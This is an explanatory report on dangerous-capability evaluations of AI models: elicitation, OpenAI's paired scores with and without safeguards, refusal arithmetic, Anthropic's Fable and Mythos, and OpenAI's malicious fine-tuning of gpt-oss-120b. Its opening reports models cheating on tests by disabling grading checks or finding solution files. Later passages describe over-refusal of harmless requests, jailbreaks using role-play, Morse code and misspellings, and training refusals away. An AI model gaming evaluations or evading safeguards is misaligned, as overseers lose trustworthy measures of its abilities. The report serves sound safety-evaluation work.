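Models can also cheat. The International Network's examples include looking up answers online, disabling the checks that grade a program, and finding solution files left in the test environment. CAISI, the American government institute, built a tool to search its old test transcripts for agents that had used their tools to cheat. METR sets a higher bar for correcting these false successes than for false failures. The evaluator may change and rerun a task only if there is a clear bug or a new human attempt shows that the task has become much easier. If reruns and exclusions significantly lower the total score, METR considers that evidence of gaming.

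Fine-tuning can cause overfitting, where the model improves on the development tasks but not on others. A much higher score on the development set than on the test set is a warning sign, particularly if the model also fails in different ways on the two. The evaluator can then test a version with less tuning. If that version does better on the test set, the fine-tuning has hidden some of the model's ability.

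Large differences between runs of the same task also need an explanation. METR gives the example of a model that scores 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 out of 10. The instructions may be ambiguous, the software may sometimes crash, or a lucky guess may earn most of the points.

The success rate should be close to 100% on the easiest tasks and fall towards zero on the hardest. Failures on easy tasks suggest poor elicitation. Successes on very hard tasks may be lucky guesses, but they may also mean that the test is now too easy to find the model's limit. METR (2026) had this problem in June, when it ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks to get a quick upper bound on the model's abilities. The model solved some tasks that no public model METR had previously tested could solve. METR concluded that it would need more hard tasks to establish a bound by testing alone.

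The evaluator can check the procedure by applying it to an older model whose abilities are well known. The International Network also recommends comparing early results with the developer's published scores, because a company hosting a model may run a compressed or misconfigured version that performs worse.

At the end, METR asks the evaluators to explain in writing every test run that fell short of the best score. They also sign a statement that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically, and that their safety margin is large enough for the improvements they expect. They don't have to rule out every possible discovery, because METR accepts that nobody can do so in advance. Another team that tried a hundred strategies might find one that produces a large gain within a week.

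In the AXRP podcast interview *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes* (2024), Barnes described a stronger form of evidence that a model's abilities are limited. Researchers would collect examples of decisions that a dangerous task requires, such as whether a strategy is promising or whether to give up and start again. If the model couldn't learn to make those decisions correctly even after fine-tuning, it probably couldn't do the task. But Barnes added that models usually do about as well as people once someone has collected enough examples, so evaluators may rarely be able to get this evidence. METR's more practical proposal is to have another team try to beat the score, and later to compare the evaluators' forecast with what the model proved able to do.

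## How far apart are the scores with and without safeguards?

Safeguards can lower a model's score on a dangerous-capability test from 59% to zero or leave it unchanged, depending mostly on whether the model refuses the questions. Much of the public evidence comes from system cards that OpenAI published between December 2024 and February 2025, when it still used the two-column scorecard from 2023. The cards cover four models: o1 and o3-mini, which reason at length before they answer; deep research, an agent that searches the web and writes reports; and GPT-4.5, then OpenAI's largest language model.

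### What OpenAI compared

In the o3-mini card, OpenAI (2025) describes its pre-mitigation models as research versions trained to answer even when the answer would be unsafe. They lack the released models' safety training and also had different post-training, the stage that turns a raw model into an assistant. The two versions therefore differ in more than whether they refuse, and they may also differ in ability.

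The o3-mini version without safeguards may also still have refused some harmful requests. OpenAI gave it and the released model a standard set of harmful requests and checked whether the outputs broke its content policy. The version without safeguards stayed within the policy at least 90% of the time in every category, and 100% of the time for requests about illicit violence. On a harder set of requests about illicit violence, it stayed within the policy 81% of the time, compared with 93% for the released model. OpenAI does not explain how a model trained not to refuse could stay within the policy so often. If it was still refusing some requests, its scores on openly dangerous questions would understate its capabilities.

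OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) reports that the company adjusted settings and tools by hand to improve the performance of the version without safeguards on hacking and coding tasks, in the runs without web access. OpenAI didn't do the same for the released version, so any lead for the version without safeguards in those runs would partly reflect the extra tuning.

The table gives paired results from these two cards and from the GPT-4.5 card, also by OpenAI (2025). The o1 result comes from the o3-mini card.

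| Test | Model | Without safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written questions on biological weapons, "magnification" stage | GPT-4.5 | 59% | 0% |
| Written questions on biological weapons, "release" stage | GPT-4.5 | 19% | 0% |
| Ordering DNA through a web browser | o3-mini | 92% | 0% |
| Virology troubleshooting, multiple choice | Deep research | 62% | 55% |
| Hazardous biology knowledge, multiple choice | Deep research | 90% | 90% |
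| Hazardous biology knowledge, multiple choice | GPT-4.5 | 83% | 85% |
| Finding a virus genome in a public database | o1 | 83% | 83% |
| Correcting faulty lab procedures | GPT-4.5 | 18% | 18% |
| Correcting faulty lab procedures | o3-mini | 18% | 23% |
| Fixing real software faults | GPT-4.5 | 35% | 38% |
| Multi-step computer tasks | GPT-4.5 | 25% | 40% |

### Where the score falls to zero

Some of the widest gaps are on written questions about making biological weapons, which OpenAI designed with Gryphon Scientific, a company with experience of dangerous pathogens in national security work. Without safeguards, GPT-4.5 scored 25% on ideation, 28% on acquisition, 59% on magnification, 0% on formulation and 19% on release. With safeguards, it scored 0% on all five stages because it refused to answer. Deep research scored above 20% on every stage without safeguards, and 0% on all the physical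 stages with them.

GPT-4.5 scored zero on formulation both with and without safeguards, at least with the prompts and tools OpenAI used. On magnification, it answered more than half the questions correctly without safeguards but declined to answer with them. Someone who saw only the safeguarded results couldn't tell these two stages apart.

The DNA-ordering result is less clear. OpenAI tested o3-mini with browsing software from Ranger, a software-testing company. The version without safeguards scored 92% at ordering DNA, and the released version scored 0%. Both scored 92% at finding a virus genome with the same browser, so the released version could evidently use it, and refusal is the most likely reason for its 0% on the order. But this is a single task with ten runs, and the released version of an older model, o1-mini, completed the order every time, so any refusals were inconsistent across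 models.

OpenAI also asked ten nuclear and radiological experts to look for dangerous help from the unsafeguarded o3-mini. They rated 61 of their 123 conversations low risk, 54 medium and 8 high, though later reviewers downgraded all eight. When OpenAI gave the released model the prompts from those eight conversations, it mostly refused, and all its responses were rated low risk. This shows that the safeguards stopped prompts written for a model that didn't refuse. An expert talking to the released model would have seen the refusal and tried something else.

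### Where the score barely moves

Safeguards make little difference to scores on questions the model has no reason to refuse. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) is a published set of multiple-choice questions on hazardous knowledge. Neither deep research nor GPT-4.5 lost any points on its 1,520 biology questions with safeguards on. GPT-4.5 also scored the same with and without safeguards on the faulty lab procedures, which are common published ones. On a general-knowledge exam in 14 languages, the versions of o3-mini with and without safeguards scored within one percentage point of each other in every language.

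Refusal training can also make a model refuse harmless questions. OpenAI tests for this with innocent requests that sound dangerous, such as how to "kill" a computer program. The o3-mini version without safeguards answered 99% of them, and the released version answered 88%. Similar refusals might explain the seven points that deep research lost on virology troubleshooting, but OpenAI does not give a reason. On 350 questions, a seven-point gap is about as large as chance could plausibly produce.

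Hacking challenges also drew few refusals. In a capture-the-flag challenge, the model must break into a deliberately vulnerable system and retrieve a hidden string of text. The safeguarded deep research model had 12 attempts at each challenge and no web access. It solved 82% of the high-school challenges, 55% of the college ones and 47% of the professional ones. These results made it the first OpenAI model rated medium in cybersecurity.

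Web access raised deep research's scores to 91% on the college challenges and 70% on the professional ones. Much of the increase came from solutions the model found online. When OpenAI removed the runs that used them, the remaining difference was within the margin of error.

The scores with and without safeguards can be equal and both be wrong. Neither version of o3-mini could reproduce any of the code changes that OpenAI's own engineers had made. OpenAI suspected that the model was following instructions poorly and misidentifying its tools, since it kept trying to use one that didn't exist. Safeguards didn't cause this failure, and METR wants evaluators to fix spurious failures like it before they score a model.

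Safety training can also lower a score without any obvious refusal. In the game MakeMeSay, a model tries to get another AI model to say a codeword without arousing its suspicion. OpenAI chose the game because playing it doesn't break any of the model's rules. The o3-mini version without safeguards won 73% of the time. A month later, OpenAI's deep research card gave o3-mini a success rate of 62%, apparently for the released version. By then OpenAI had stopped plotting versions without safeguards on this test, saying the model does not refuse. If the two figures are comparable, that reasoning is wrong for o3-mini, because the released version understated the model's ability by 11 points.

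### When the safeguarded version scores higher

Scores can be higher with safeguards than without them, which could not happen if safeguards only added refusals. GPT-4.5 completed 40% of a set of multi-step computer tasks with safeguards and 25% without them. The tasks are steps an AI system might take to acquire resources for itself, such as setting up a server to run another model.

OpenAI gives no reason for this result. Most likely, the two versions had different post-training, and the released version learned to follow instructions or use tools better. Companies have more reason to improve the version customers will use. In the o3-mini card, OpenAI reports an even larger gap for an earlier model, o1-preview, whose released version found the virus genome 100% of the time while the version without safeguards never did. A gap that wide on a simple lookup task probably comes from a mistake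 in using the tools.

Chance could explain the smaller reversals. The two versions of o3-mini differ by five points on faulty lab procedures, or about five questions out of 108. The two versions of GPT-4.5 differ by three points on software faults, or about 14 tasks out of 477. Gaps of this size would be common between two versions of equal ability. OpenAI's published confidence intervals don't show whether the gaps are due to chance, because they cover only the variation between repeated attempts at the same problems and not the uncertainty from the choice of problems. OpenAI also warns that the intervals can be too narrow.

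A higher score for the safeguarded version also reveals an elicitation gap. If the released GPT-4.5 can complete 40% of the computer tasks, 25% underestimates what the model could do without safeguards. An attacker who removed the refusals from the released version would probably keep its better tool use, so the evaluator should use the higher score as the lower bound on the model's ability.

### The arithmetic of refusal

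Suppose a model refuses a share *r* of the tasks in a test and succeeds on a share *a* of those it attempts. If a refusal counts as a failure, then:

score = (1 − *r*) × *a*

A model that refuses 90% of the tasks and solves 60% of the rest scores 0.1 × 0.6, or 6%. With the same ability but no refusals, it would score 60%.

It is tempting to work backwards, dividing the 6% by the 10% of tasks attempted, and conclude that the model's true ability is 60%. But the refused tasks may be easier or harder than the others. If the model would solve a share *b* of the refused tasks, then:

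ability = (1 − *r*) × *a* + *r* × *b*

Nobody can observe *b* while the model is refusing. In a weapons test, the model may attempt the textbook questions and refuse the detailed ones, which are probably harder. If it could solve only 20% of the refused tasks, its ability would be 24%. Or it may refuse questions that name a pathogen and attempt obscure ones that don't. If it could solve 90% of the refused tasks, its ability would be 87%. If *b* is unknown, its ability could be anywhere from 6% to 96%. When the model refuses everything, as GPT-4.5 did on the weapons questions, it scores zero and its ability could be anywhere from 0% to 100%.

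If the versions with and without safeguards are equally able, an evaluator can estimate the refusal rate as one minus the ratio of the post-mitigation score to the pre-mitigation score. For the deep research model on virology troubleshooting, this gives 1 − 55/62, or about 11%. For GPT-4.5 on the computer tasks, it gives 1 − 40/25, or −60%. A refusal rate can't be negative, so the two versions of GPT-4.5 can't have been equally able on those tasks. Readers wouldn't need to estimate the refusal rate if system cards reported the number of refusals for each test.

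The effect of refusals also depends on how many attempts the user makes. Suppose each attempt by the model with a 6% score is independent, including whether it refuses. A user who tries 12 times, as OpenAI's models could on the hacking challenges, would succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.94¹², or 52%. If the model instead refuses the same tasks every time, asking again doesn't help on those tasks. A test with one attempt per task can't show which of these is happening.

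### A low score and a determined user

A low post-mitigation score from a test like this shows only that the model declined the questions as the evaluator worded them. The model might still answer if a user reworded the questions, split them into harmless-looking parts or used a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around refusals.

A model that reliably refuses plain requests can still have weak defences against a good jailbreak. GPT-4.5 refused the biological weapons questions so consistently that it scored zero on every stage. OpenAI also ran it on StrongREJECT, an academic test of resistance to common jailbreaks. Against the most effective tenth of jailbreaks for each request, GPT-4.5 gave safe responses only 34% of the time, compared with 87% for o1. On a different set of jailbreaks, written by people, GPT-4.5 gave safe responses 99% of the time. These tests use other requests, so they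 don't show how often a jailbreak would have worked on the weapons questions.

OpenAI hired people to attack deep research, and they got past some of its refusals with role-play, euphemisms, Morse code and deliberate misspellings. None of these requires much skill, but OpenAI reports that they worked on harmful requests in general and doesn't report whether they work on its biology test.

OpenAI's system cards report the post-mitigation scores on the weapons questions, but OpenAI did not treat the zeros as proof of low risk. Its Safety Advisory Group gave o3-mini the same risk ratings with and without safeguards, "to err on the side of caution". GPT-4.5 and deep research both kept a medium rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats with their safeguards on.

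### Two reports in place of two scores

In April 2025, OpenAI dropped the second score meant to show the effect of safeguards. Under the second version of its *Preparedness Framework*, a Capabilities Report instead covers what the model can do, and a Safeguards Report covers how the company will prevent harm. OpenAI notes that Anthropic had adopted a similar arrangement.

The Capabilities Report collects results from a version of the model that rarely refuses. The Safety Advisory Group uses the report to judge whether the model has reached a High or Critical threshold, or whether it needs more testing. OpenAI describes the report as a renamed version of its earlier scorecard, but the report has no post-mitigation column.

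If the model reaches High, OpenAI needs adequate safeguards before releasing it. The Safeguards Report lists the ways the model could cause severe harm in that release and the particular safeguards against each. It also covers how well the safeguards work, how much risk remains and what the evidence leaves out. At Critical, the safeguards must also be adequate during development.

Under its new scheme, OpenAI can defend a release against concerns about misuse by arguing that the model refuses harmful requests and resists jailbreaks, that monitoring will catch misuse before the harm grows too large, or that the people with access can be trusted. Rerunning the capability test might pick up refusals, but the evidence for the first argument also has to include attempts to get past them. A rerun can't measure the effect of monitoring or restricted access.

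OpenAI dropped the low and medium levels from the framework because, it said, they played no operational part in its work. Models rated low or medium could both be released, so the distinction between them didn't affect release decisions. OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion under the framework and made nuclear and radiological risks a research category with no threshold.

### Stein-Perlman's criticism, and what the change cost

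Zach Stein-Perlman, who writes about AI companies' safety practices, thought the new structure was clearly better. In AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, he calls the old plan of rerunning capability tests with safeguards on "totally inadequate". He argues that safeguards usually work when someone asks directly, but users can get around them with jailbreaks.

This criticism is right about the published results, where the zeros came from models refusing plain questions. It is slightly unfair to the 2023 framework, which called for the best known elicitation techniques both before and after mitigation. If OpenAI had attacked the safeguards in each post-mitigation test, the post-mitigation score would have been much more informative. But a single percentage would still have depended on how skilled the attackers were and how long they had.

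Stein-Perlman also accuses OpenAI of ignoring its commitment to test versions fine-tuned for particular kinds of misuse, and the published evidence mostly supports this criticism. Such fine-tuning differs from training a model to be generally helpful, which removes refusals but doesn't give the model practice at the dangerous task. The o3-mini card mentions "custom model training" as one way to draw out abilities, and it includes a fine-tuned GPT-4o in the laboratory automation test. However, OpenAI does not describe fine-tuning o3-mini itself for any specific misuse, and for GPT-4.5 it mentions only custom scaffolds and prompts.

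He is less satisfied with how the new framework defines success. It requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, a phrase that could describe almost any standard. He also doubts that a low rate of jailbreaks in past use is much evidence of how well a new model would resist repeated attacks by a sophisticated team. A company could write a thorough Safeguards Report that still leaves outsiders unable to judge whether the evidence is strong enough.

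The change also made models harder to compare. When both results came from the same test, readers could see that safeguards lowered deep research's score by seven points on virology questions and to zero on the physical stages of the weapons questions. A Safeguards Report may instead give the share of jailbreaks blocked, the share of misuse that monitoring catches, and an argument about who has access. This evidence is a better measure of safeguards, but readers can't subtract it from a capability score.

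Without the lower levels, some changes between models are harder to see. In February 2025, OpenAI rated deep research medium in biology and warned that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices make known biological threats. The first system card under the new framework covered o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI reported that neither reached High in any tracked category. A model just short of the threshold would get the same rating as one far below it, so readers have to check the individual test results to tell the two apart. Later that year, OpenAI decided to treat GPT-5 Thinking as High in biology and chemistry.

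The old comparison never cleanly isolated the effect of safeguards, because the models in its two columns also differed in training and tuning. It was most useful for identifying gaps too large for those differences to explain, and for following one test across several models. OpenAI could have kept publishing the pairs of scores alongside the Safeguards Report, with a count of refusals and a separate result for jailbreaks.

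### Fable and Mythos: one model, two sets of safeguards

Anthropic now sells two products that allow a similar comparison. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable, the general release, and Mythos, the restricted one, as the same underlying model. Organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos through Anthropic's verification programmes. Because the weights are the same, any real difference in their scores should come from the safeguards, which was not true of OpenAI's pairs.

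Anthropic first put both products in one benchmark table in September 2026, when it released version 5.1. *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, a blog post by paddo (2026), points to a gap of 5.1 percentage points on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work. Anthropic attributed the gap to Fable's cybersecurity safeguards, although, according to paddo, the tasks had nothing to do with cybersecurity. The gap therefore measures how much the safeguards reduce performance for legitimate users, not how much they hinder attackers.

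The refusal formula needs a small change here because Fable's safeguards can pass a request to a weaker model instead of refusing it. If they pass on a share *f* of the tasks, the gap between the two products' scores is *f* multiplied by the difference between the two models' success rates on those tasks. If Mythos would solve 70% of them and the weaker model 50%, a gap of 5.1 points would mean the safeguards had passed on about a quarter of the test. If the weaker model would solve only 20%, they would have passed on about a tenth. These success rates are invented, but they show why we can't work out from the gap alone how often the safeguards intervened.

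paddo reports that in Anthropic's attack tests on version 5.1, every successful attack ran on the weaker fallback model. An attacker who gets harmful help that way gets only what the weaker model can provide. A post-mitigation score for Fable therefore has to cover both models and the software that chooses between them.

Mythos still has refusal training, so it is not a fully pre-mitigation version. In the version 5.1 system card, Anthropic reports that Mythos refused malicious coding and computer-use requests about as often as other recent Claude models. The difference between Fable's and Mythos's scores therefore shows only the effect of Fable's additional safeguards. To measure the effect of all of Fable's safeguards, Anthropic would have to compare it with a helpful-only version of the same model.

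A post-mitigation score can also go out of date while the model stays the same. In August 2026, Anthropic loosened Fable 5's safeguards so that they blocked about 85% fewer biology requests, because they had been blocking too much harmless work. The safeguards continued to block virology, toxicology and other work that could also help someone make a weapon, according to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). A post-mitigation score from before that change would no longer describe the product, but the pre-mitigation score would still be valid because the weights had not changed.

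### What companies publish now

For its September release, Anthropic ran its dangerous-capability tests on Mythos 5.1, which has lighter safeguards than Fable, the version most people use. It took some biology scores from an earlier helpful-only version. This is a reasonable way to estimate ability, since Fable's safeguards would interfere with the tests, but it leaves Fable without a matching score on them.

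Anthropic reported results with and without safeguards for its influence-campaign test on Claude Opus 5. The helpful-only version scored low, and the fully trained version refused. Together, these results are more reassuring than either alone, because the model lacked the ability as far as Anthropic could elicit it, and an ordinary user would also have met a refusal. If the helpful-only version had succeeded, the refusal would have been the only protection, and Anthropic would have needed evidence that it could withstand an attack.

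Under its framework, OpenAI must publish capability results for each tracked category when it releases a major model. If the model is above the High threshold, OpenAI must also publish information about the safeguards, though it may summarise or redact either part. The framework doesn't require OpenAI to report results from the same test with safeguards on and off. This matters more now that OpenAI relies more on safeguards. GPT-5.4 Thinking, released in March 2026, was the company's first general-purpose model with safeguards for High cybersecurity capability, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026).

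Outside testers can supply some of the missing comparisons. SecureBio, for example, tested several variants of one GPT-6.2 Astra checkpoint. An evaluator can use such tests to work out how much the filters and the model's own refusals each contribute, which isn't possible with OpenAI's pairs from early 2025.

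## What has fine-tuning open-weight models for the worst case shown?

Developers of open-weight models had tended to estimate the danger by reporting how often the released version refused unsafe prompts, even though attackers can train the refusals away. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, it fine-tuned the model as an attacker might, to make it as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) report in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that this malicious fine-tuning substantially raised several biology scores but barely changed the hacking scores. OpenAI concluded that the model had not reached its High threshold in either field.

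### The attacker OpenAI imitated

The imagined attacker has technical skill, good infrastructure for reinforcement learning, the ability to collect training data on dangerous subjects, and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but is assumed to be unable to build a model like gpt-oss-120b from scratch. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) says the original training run took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips. If each hour costs $2, that comes to about $4 million, which a seven-figure budget could cover. The assumption that the attacker can't build such a model therefore depends largely on the attacker's lack of expertise.

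This attacker is still far more capable than the novices OpenAI's biology threshold is about. A model reaches High in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. Wallace and colleagues note that even assembling some of the training data probably took more expertise than a novice has, which is one reason they treat their results as informative about the upper bound for novices. But a skilled team could do the training once and publish the model for novices to use. People have already released "uncensored" versions of many open models.

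OpenAI trained the model in two ways. To remove refusals, it added a stage of reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for complying with unsafe prompts. Refusals fell to nearly 0%, and with a little adjustment the model kept its performance on general science questions.

OpenAI also trained the model to improve its skill in each domain, using the same system it uses to train its reasoning models. For biology, OpenAI gave the model a web browser and trained it on public, in-house and synthetic data. In early experiments, the model was furthest behind human experts at debugging laboratory procedures, so OpenAI used its o3 model to insert errors into existing procedures and trained gpt-oss-120b to find them. For cybersecurity, OpenAI gave the model a command line and common security tools and trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges. OpenAI published only an outline of these methods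 and kept the modified weights private.

OpenAI did not fine-tune gpt-oss-120b for AI self-improvement, the remaining category in its framework. It judged that the model was far from High capability there and that a little more training was unlikely to change much. It also did not fine-tune the smaller of the two models it released, gpt-oss-20b, which is less capable but runs on a machine with 16 gigabytes of memory.

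OpenAI then asked whether the fine-tuned model reached High and whether it could do more than existing open-weight models. To answer the first question, OpenAI mainly compared the model with o3, a closed model it had rated below High. The biology tests used a helpful-only version of o3, and the cybersecurity tests used the ordinary version, which refused only 0.7% of the time. To answer the second, OpenAI compared gpt-oss-120b with three Chinese open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking.

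### What happened to the biology scores

The released version of gpt-oss-120b scored zero on a set of long-form questions about the stages of making a biological weapon, because it refused to answer. GPT-4.5 had also scored zero when OpenAI tested it on similar questions. After malicious fine-tuning, gpt-oss-120b passed the expert baseline.

The study's other biology tests mostly use harmless stand-ins, which the released model rarely refused. The table combines the baselines from the study and the model card.

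| Test | Expert baseline | Fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Long-form questions on making a biological weapon | About 20% | Above |
| Hands-on knowledge and troubleshooting, multiple choice | 63% for a strong individual expert; 80% for the experts' most common answers | Above the first figure, below the second |
| Correcting faulty published lab procedures (ProtocolQA) | 42% for the median expert; 54% for a stronger baseline | Below both |
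| Correcting faulty unpublished lab procedures (TroubleshootingBench) | 36.4% for a strong individual expert | Below |

OpenAI created TroubleshootingBench for this study. Scientists with PhDs wrote out 52 procedures they had used in the laboratory, with three questions about each. The procedures can't be found online, so a model with a browser can't simply look up the answers. Twelve experts took a shorter version with one question per procedure, and OpenAI used the 80th percentile of their scores as the baseline.

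The fine-tuned model could write about dangerous biology at or above the level of the experts in the comparison, but it was still worse than good experts at working out why an experiment had failed, even after extra training on debugging. If troubleshooting is what usually stops novices, they would still get stuck there with the model's help. But none of these tests puts a novice in a laboratory with the model, so none measures the threshold directly.

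The fine-tuned model scored one point above o3 on hands-on knowledge and below it on OpenAI's other biology tests. On four further tests that SecureBio ran with OpenAI, the fine-tuned model scored on average about as well as o3 and three to five points above DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser. OpenAI says SecureBio's wider assessment, which also included tasks for agents and manual attempts to draw out dangerous help, ranked the model below o3 in reliability and depth.

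On two biology tests, OpenAI asked several copies of the model the same question and took the most common answer, but this did not raise the scores.

### What happened to the hacking scores

OpenAI used easier capture-the-flag challenges for training and saved the professional ones for the final test. It also blocked websites that contained solutions. The fine-tuned model did slightly better than the original on the professional challenges, but the difference was within the margin of error. OpenAI's model card puts the fine-tuned model three percentage points below o3.

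OpenAI also tested the models on five simulated networks, four easy and one of medium difficulty. To succeed, a model had to plan and carry out an attack in several steps, such as finding a password on one machine and using it to reach another. Every model, including o3, scored 0% without help.

OpenAI has published conflicting accounts of how the models performed when given hints in the form of a rough plan of the attack. Wallace and colleagues write that all models scored 0% "unless they were given hints", which implies that at least one succeeded with them. According to the model card, no model solved any scenario even with hints. The study tested a near-final version of gpt-oss-120b and the card reports results for the released one, but that doesn't obviously explain the difference. In both accounts, no model completed an attack without hints.

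OpenAI then tried other ways to draw out hacking ability. It trained gpt-oss-120b on successful attempts by an internal precursor to o3, both as written and after gpt-oss-120b had reworded them. OpenAI also had the model propose several next steps at each point and choose the best. None of these methods added more than four percentage points or brought the model up to o3's level.

An attacker could also just keep trying. To estimate how far this would go, Wallace and colleagues fitted a curve to the share of challenges solved within *k* attempts:

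share solved = 1 − (1 − *p*)^(*k*^α)

Here *p* is the chance of success on one attempt, and α accounts for a model's tendency to repeat its mistakes. Attempts are independent when α is 1, but when α is smaller, each retry adds less than the one before. With a hypothetical *p* of 10%, a model would need about 13 attempts to have a 75% chance of succeeding if α were 1, and about 173 if α were 0.5.

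Wallace and colleagues estimated from the actual results that gpt-oss-120b would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to reach 75%, though they call the estimate naive. Hundreds of attempts might be practical for a well-funded group searching open-source code for flaws on its own machines, but an intruder in someone else's network would probably be noticed long before then.

### Why biology moved and cybersecurity did not

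According to Wallace and colleagues, most of the biology improvement came from removing refusals and from browsing. Neither could improve hacking performance much, because the original model never refused the cybersecurity tests and the fine-tuned model rarely benefited from its browser. It didn't try to browse in 74% of attempts, and it found something useful by browsing in only 4%.

Most of the model's remaining failures in cybersecurity came from errors that had little to do with security, such as running commands that took too long, misreading the output of its tools, ignoring hints, guessing answers and abandoning promising approaches. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss-120b extensively to work as an agent, so it is not surprising that training it on 264 more challenges made little difference.

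This suggests that an evaluator with a limited budget should remove refusals and provide a good browser before paying for specialist training data. However, the evidence comes from only one model, and a developer that had done less agent training before release might see larger gains in cybersecurity. A newer model that manages its time and tools well might also benefit more from security training, because more of its remaining failures would come from a lack of security knowledge.

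### What OpenAI's worst case leaves out

The fine-tuned model is the most dangerous version OpenAI managed to make, but Wallace and colleagues give several reasons why somebody else might make a more dangerous one. Their training datasets were fairly small and had gaps. For example, they included plenty of cryptography challenges but no real software flaws that were still unknown to the vendor. Their scaffolds were simple, with one agent using a browser or a command line, although other researchers had got better results by having a lead agent delegate work to other agents. They also did no further general training on documents, which an attacker could use to restore hazardous biology information that OpenAI had filtered out.

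The comparison with other open models has a different weakness. OpenAI didn't maliciously fine-tune DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 or Qwen 3 Thinking, and mostly tested them without the browser that gpt-oss-120b had, so their scores understate what an attacker could get out of them. To check how much browsing might help, OpenAI tested Perplexity Deep Research, a commercial product reportedly built on DeepSeek R1.

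This unequal treatment makes gpt-oss-120b look more dangerous relative to its rivals than it probably was. If an untuned rival matches the fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b, the rival's worst case is probably at least as bad. That supports OpenAI's conclusion that its release added little. But nobody had measured the worst case for the rivals used as the benchmark, and one of them might have been closer to High than its score suggested.

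Test scores also don't measure some of what makes a model useful to an attacker. Wallace and colleagues mention how easy a model is to fine-tune and run, and how often it makes things up. The larger gpt-oss model fits on a single 80-gigabyte processor, so an attacker might prefer it to a model with the same score that needs many processors.

### Marginal risk and absolute risk

The absolute risk of releasing a model is the harm people could do with it. The marginal risk is the part of that harm they couldn't already do with other available tools. A model can have a high absolute risk and almost no marginal risk if an equally dangerous one is already free to download.

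Wallace and colleagues gave marginal risk more weight than OpenAI had in earlier releases because, they say, a developer can do little about an open-weight model after releasing it. That doesn't clearly justify the change, since an irreversible release is also a reason to be strict about absolute risk. A better argument is that withholding a model prevents little harm if attackers can download an equivalent.

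On this measure, gpt-oss-120b did well. The fine-tuned version was generally the most capable open model in OpenAI's biology tests, but by small margins. It was about level with Kimi K2 on hands-on knowledge, slightly ahead of DeepSeek R1-0528 at correcting published procedures, and within the margin of error of all three rivals on the long-form weapons questions. It was clearly ahead of them only on TroubleshootingBench, where the original version was also clearly ahead. Without fine-tuning or browsing, gpt-oss-120b had a rival at or near its level on most of the tests.

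The result depended partly on timing. OpenAI at first compared its model mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528, and SecureBio found that the fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b generally did better. Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came out partway through the work, and OpenAI cites them in concluding that gpt-oss-120b did not significantly advance the state of the art. The same model would have had a higher marginal risk if OpenAI had released it a couple of months earlier.

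A rule based only on marginal risk can also permit a large increase in danger through many small ones. Suppose a model scoring 60 on some test would give novices serious help with a weapon, and the best open model scores 40. If each new release beats the previous best by four points, every developer can truthfully say its model adds little, yet the fifth release reaches 60. Wallace and colleagues warn about this and advise developers to consider absolute risk as well, so that a series of releases doesn't reach High or Critical without any obvious jump.

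Their case for release relied on both measures, since the fine-tuned model stayed below High and added little to what was already available. In the original abstract of *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, they wrote that the results "contributed to our decision to release the model". The later conference version replaces this with a claim about marginal risk, concluding that the net new harm from the release is limited.

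### METR's review

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang to review its method before the release. METR worked from an early draft of the study, a description of the training data, and transcripts from a maliciously fine-tuned version of another model, o4-mini. OpenAI ran the gpt-oss-120b experiments afterwards, so METR could influence the experiments but did not independently check the results.

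OpenAI asked only for recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days, and METR didn't assess whether publishing the weights was a good idea. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and had to submit its account to OpenAI for approval. METR says this did not change its conclusions, but OpenAI had it remove a reference to differences between the draft and the published study.

METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as highly urgent. By METR's account, OpenAI counted nine of the 17 as adopted. METR's own table adds up to eight:

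| Type of recommendation | Made | Implemented, by METR's count |
|---|---|---|
| Better elicitation | 7 | 5 |
| Additional tests | 6 | 2 |
| Safeguards | 1 | 0 |
| Other information | 3 | 1 |

According to the model card, OpenAI received 22 recommendations from all the reviewers combined and acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that reviewers had marked as urgent.

METR found that OpenAI had implemented five of its six urgent recommendations, and these changes matter more than the disagreement over one recommendation. For instance, OpenAI used synthetic data on faulty lab procedures in response to METR's request for training that more closely resembled ProtocolQA. OpenAI also corrected an earlier version of ProtocolQA, which had overstated how well models did, and reran all the models.

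METR concentrated on ProtocolQA because it was the only one of OpenAI's four biology tests on which o3 had not already beaten the expert baseline. Whether a model counted as High seemed to depend heavily on this test. Another recommendation to OpenAI was to drop it from the criteria, since it covers real troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI kept it, saying it measured something the other tests did not.

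METR thought OpenAI had only partly addressed one urgent recommendation, which was to publish clear criteria for rating a model High. OpenAI replied that it decides this through a "holistic process". When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but it did not share them, the reasons for them or how it had registered them.

This makes the main conclusion hard for outsiders to check. On the multiple-choice test of hands-on knowledge, every model in the comparison beat the 63% baseline, but none beat the 80% baseline. METR's count of three tests out of four presumably uses the lower figure. Readers can see that gpt-oss-120b fell short on troubleshooting, but they can't tell how close it came to a High rating without knowing both which baseline OpenAI uses and how many tests a model must pass.

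METR also points out a limit in the threat model. A biology company with more resources than the attacker OpenAI imagined might retrain the model extensively for legitimate work and publish the new weights, which somebody else could then misuse. METR's review did not cover this scenario.

### Later open-weight models

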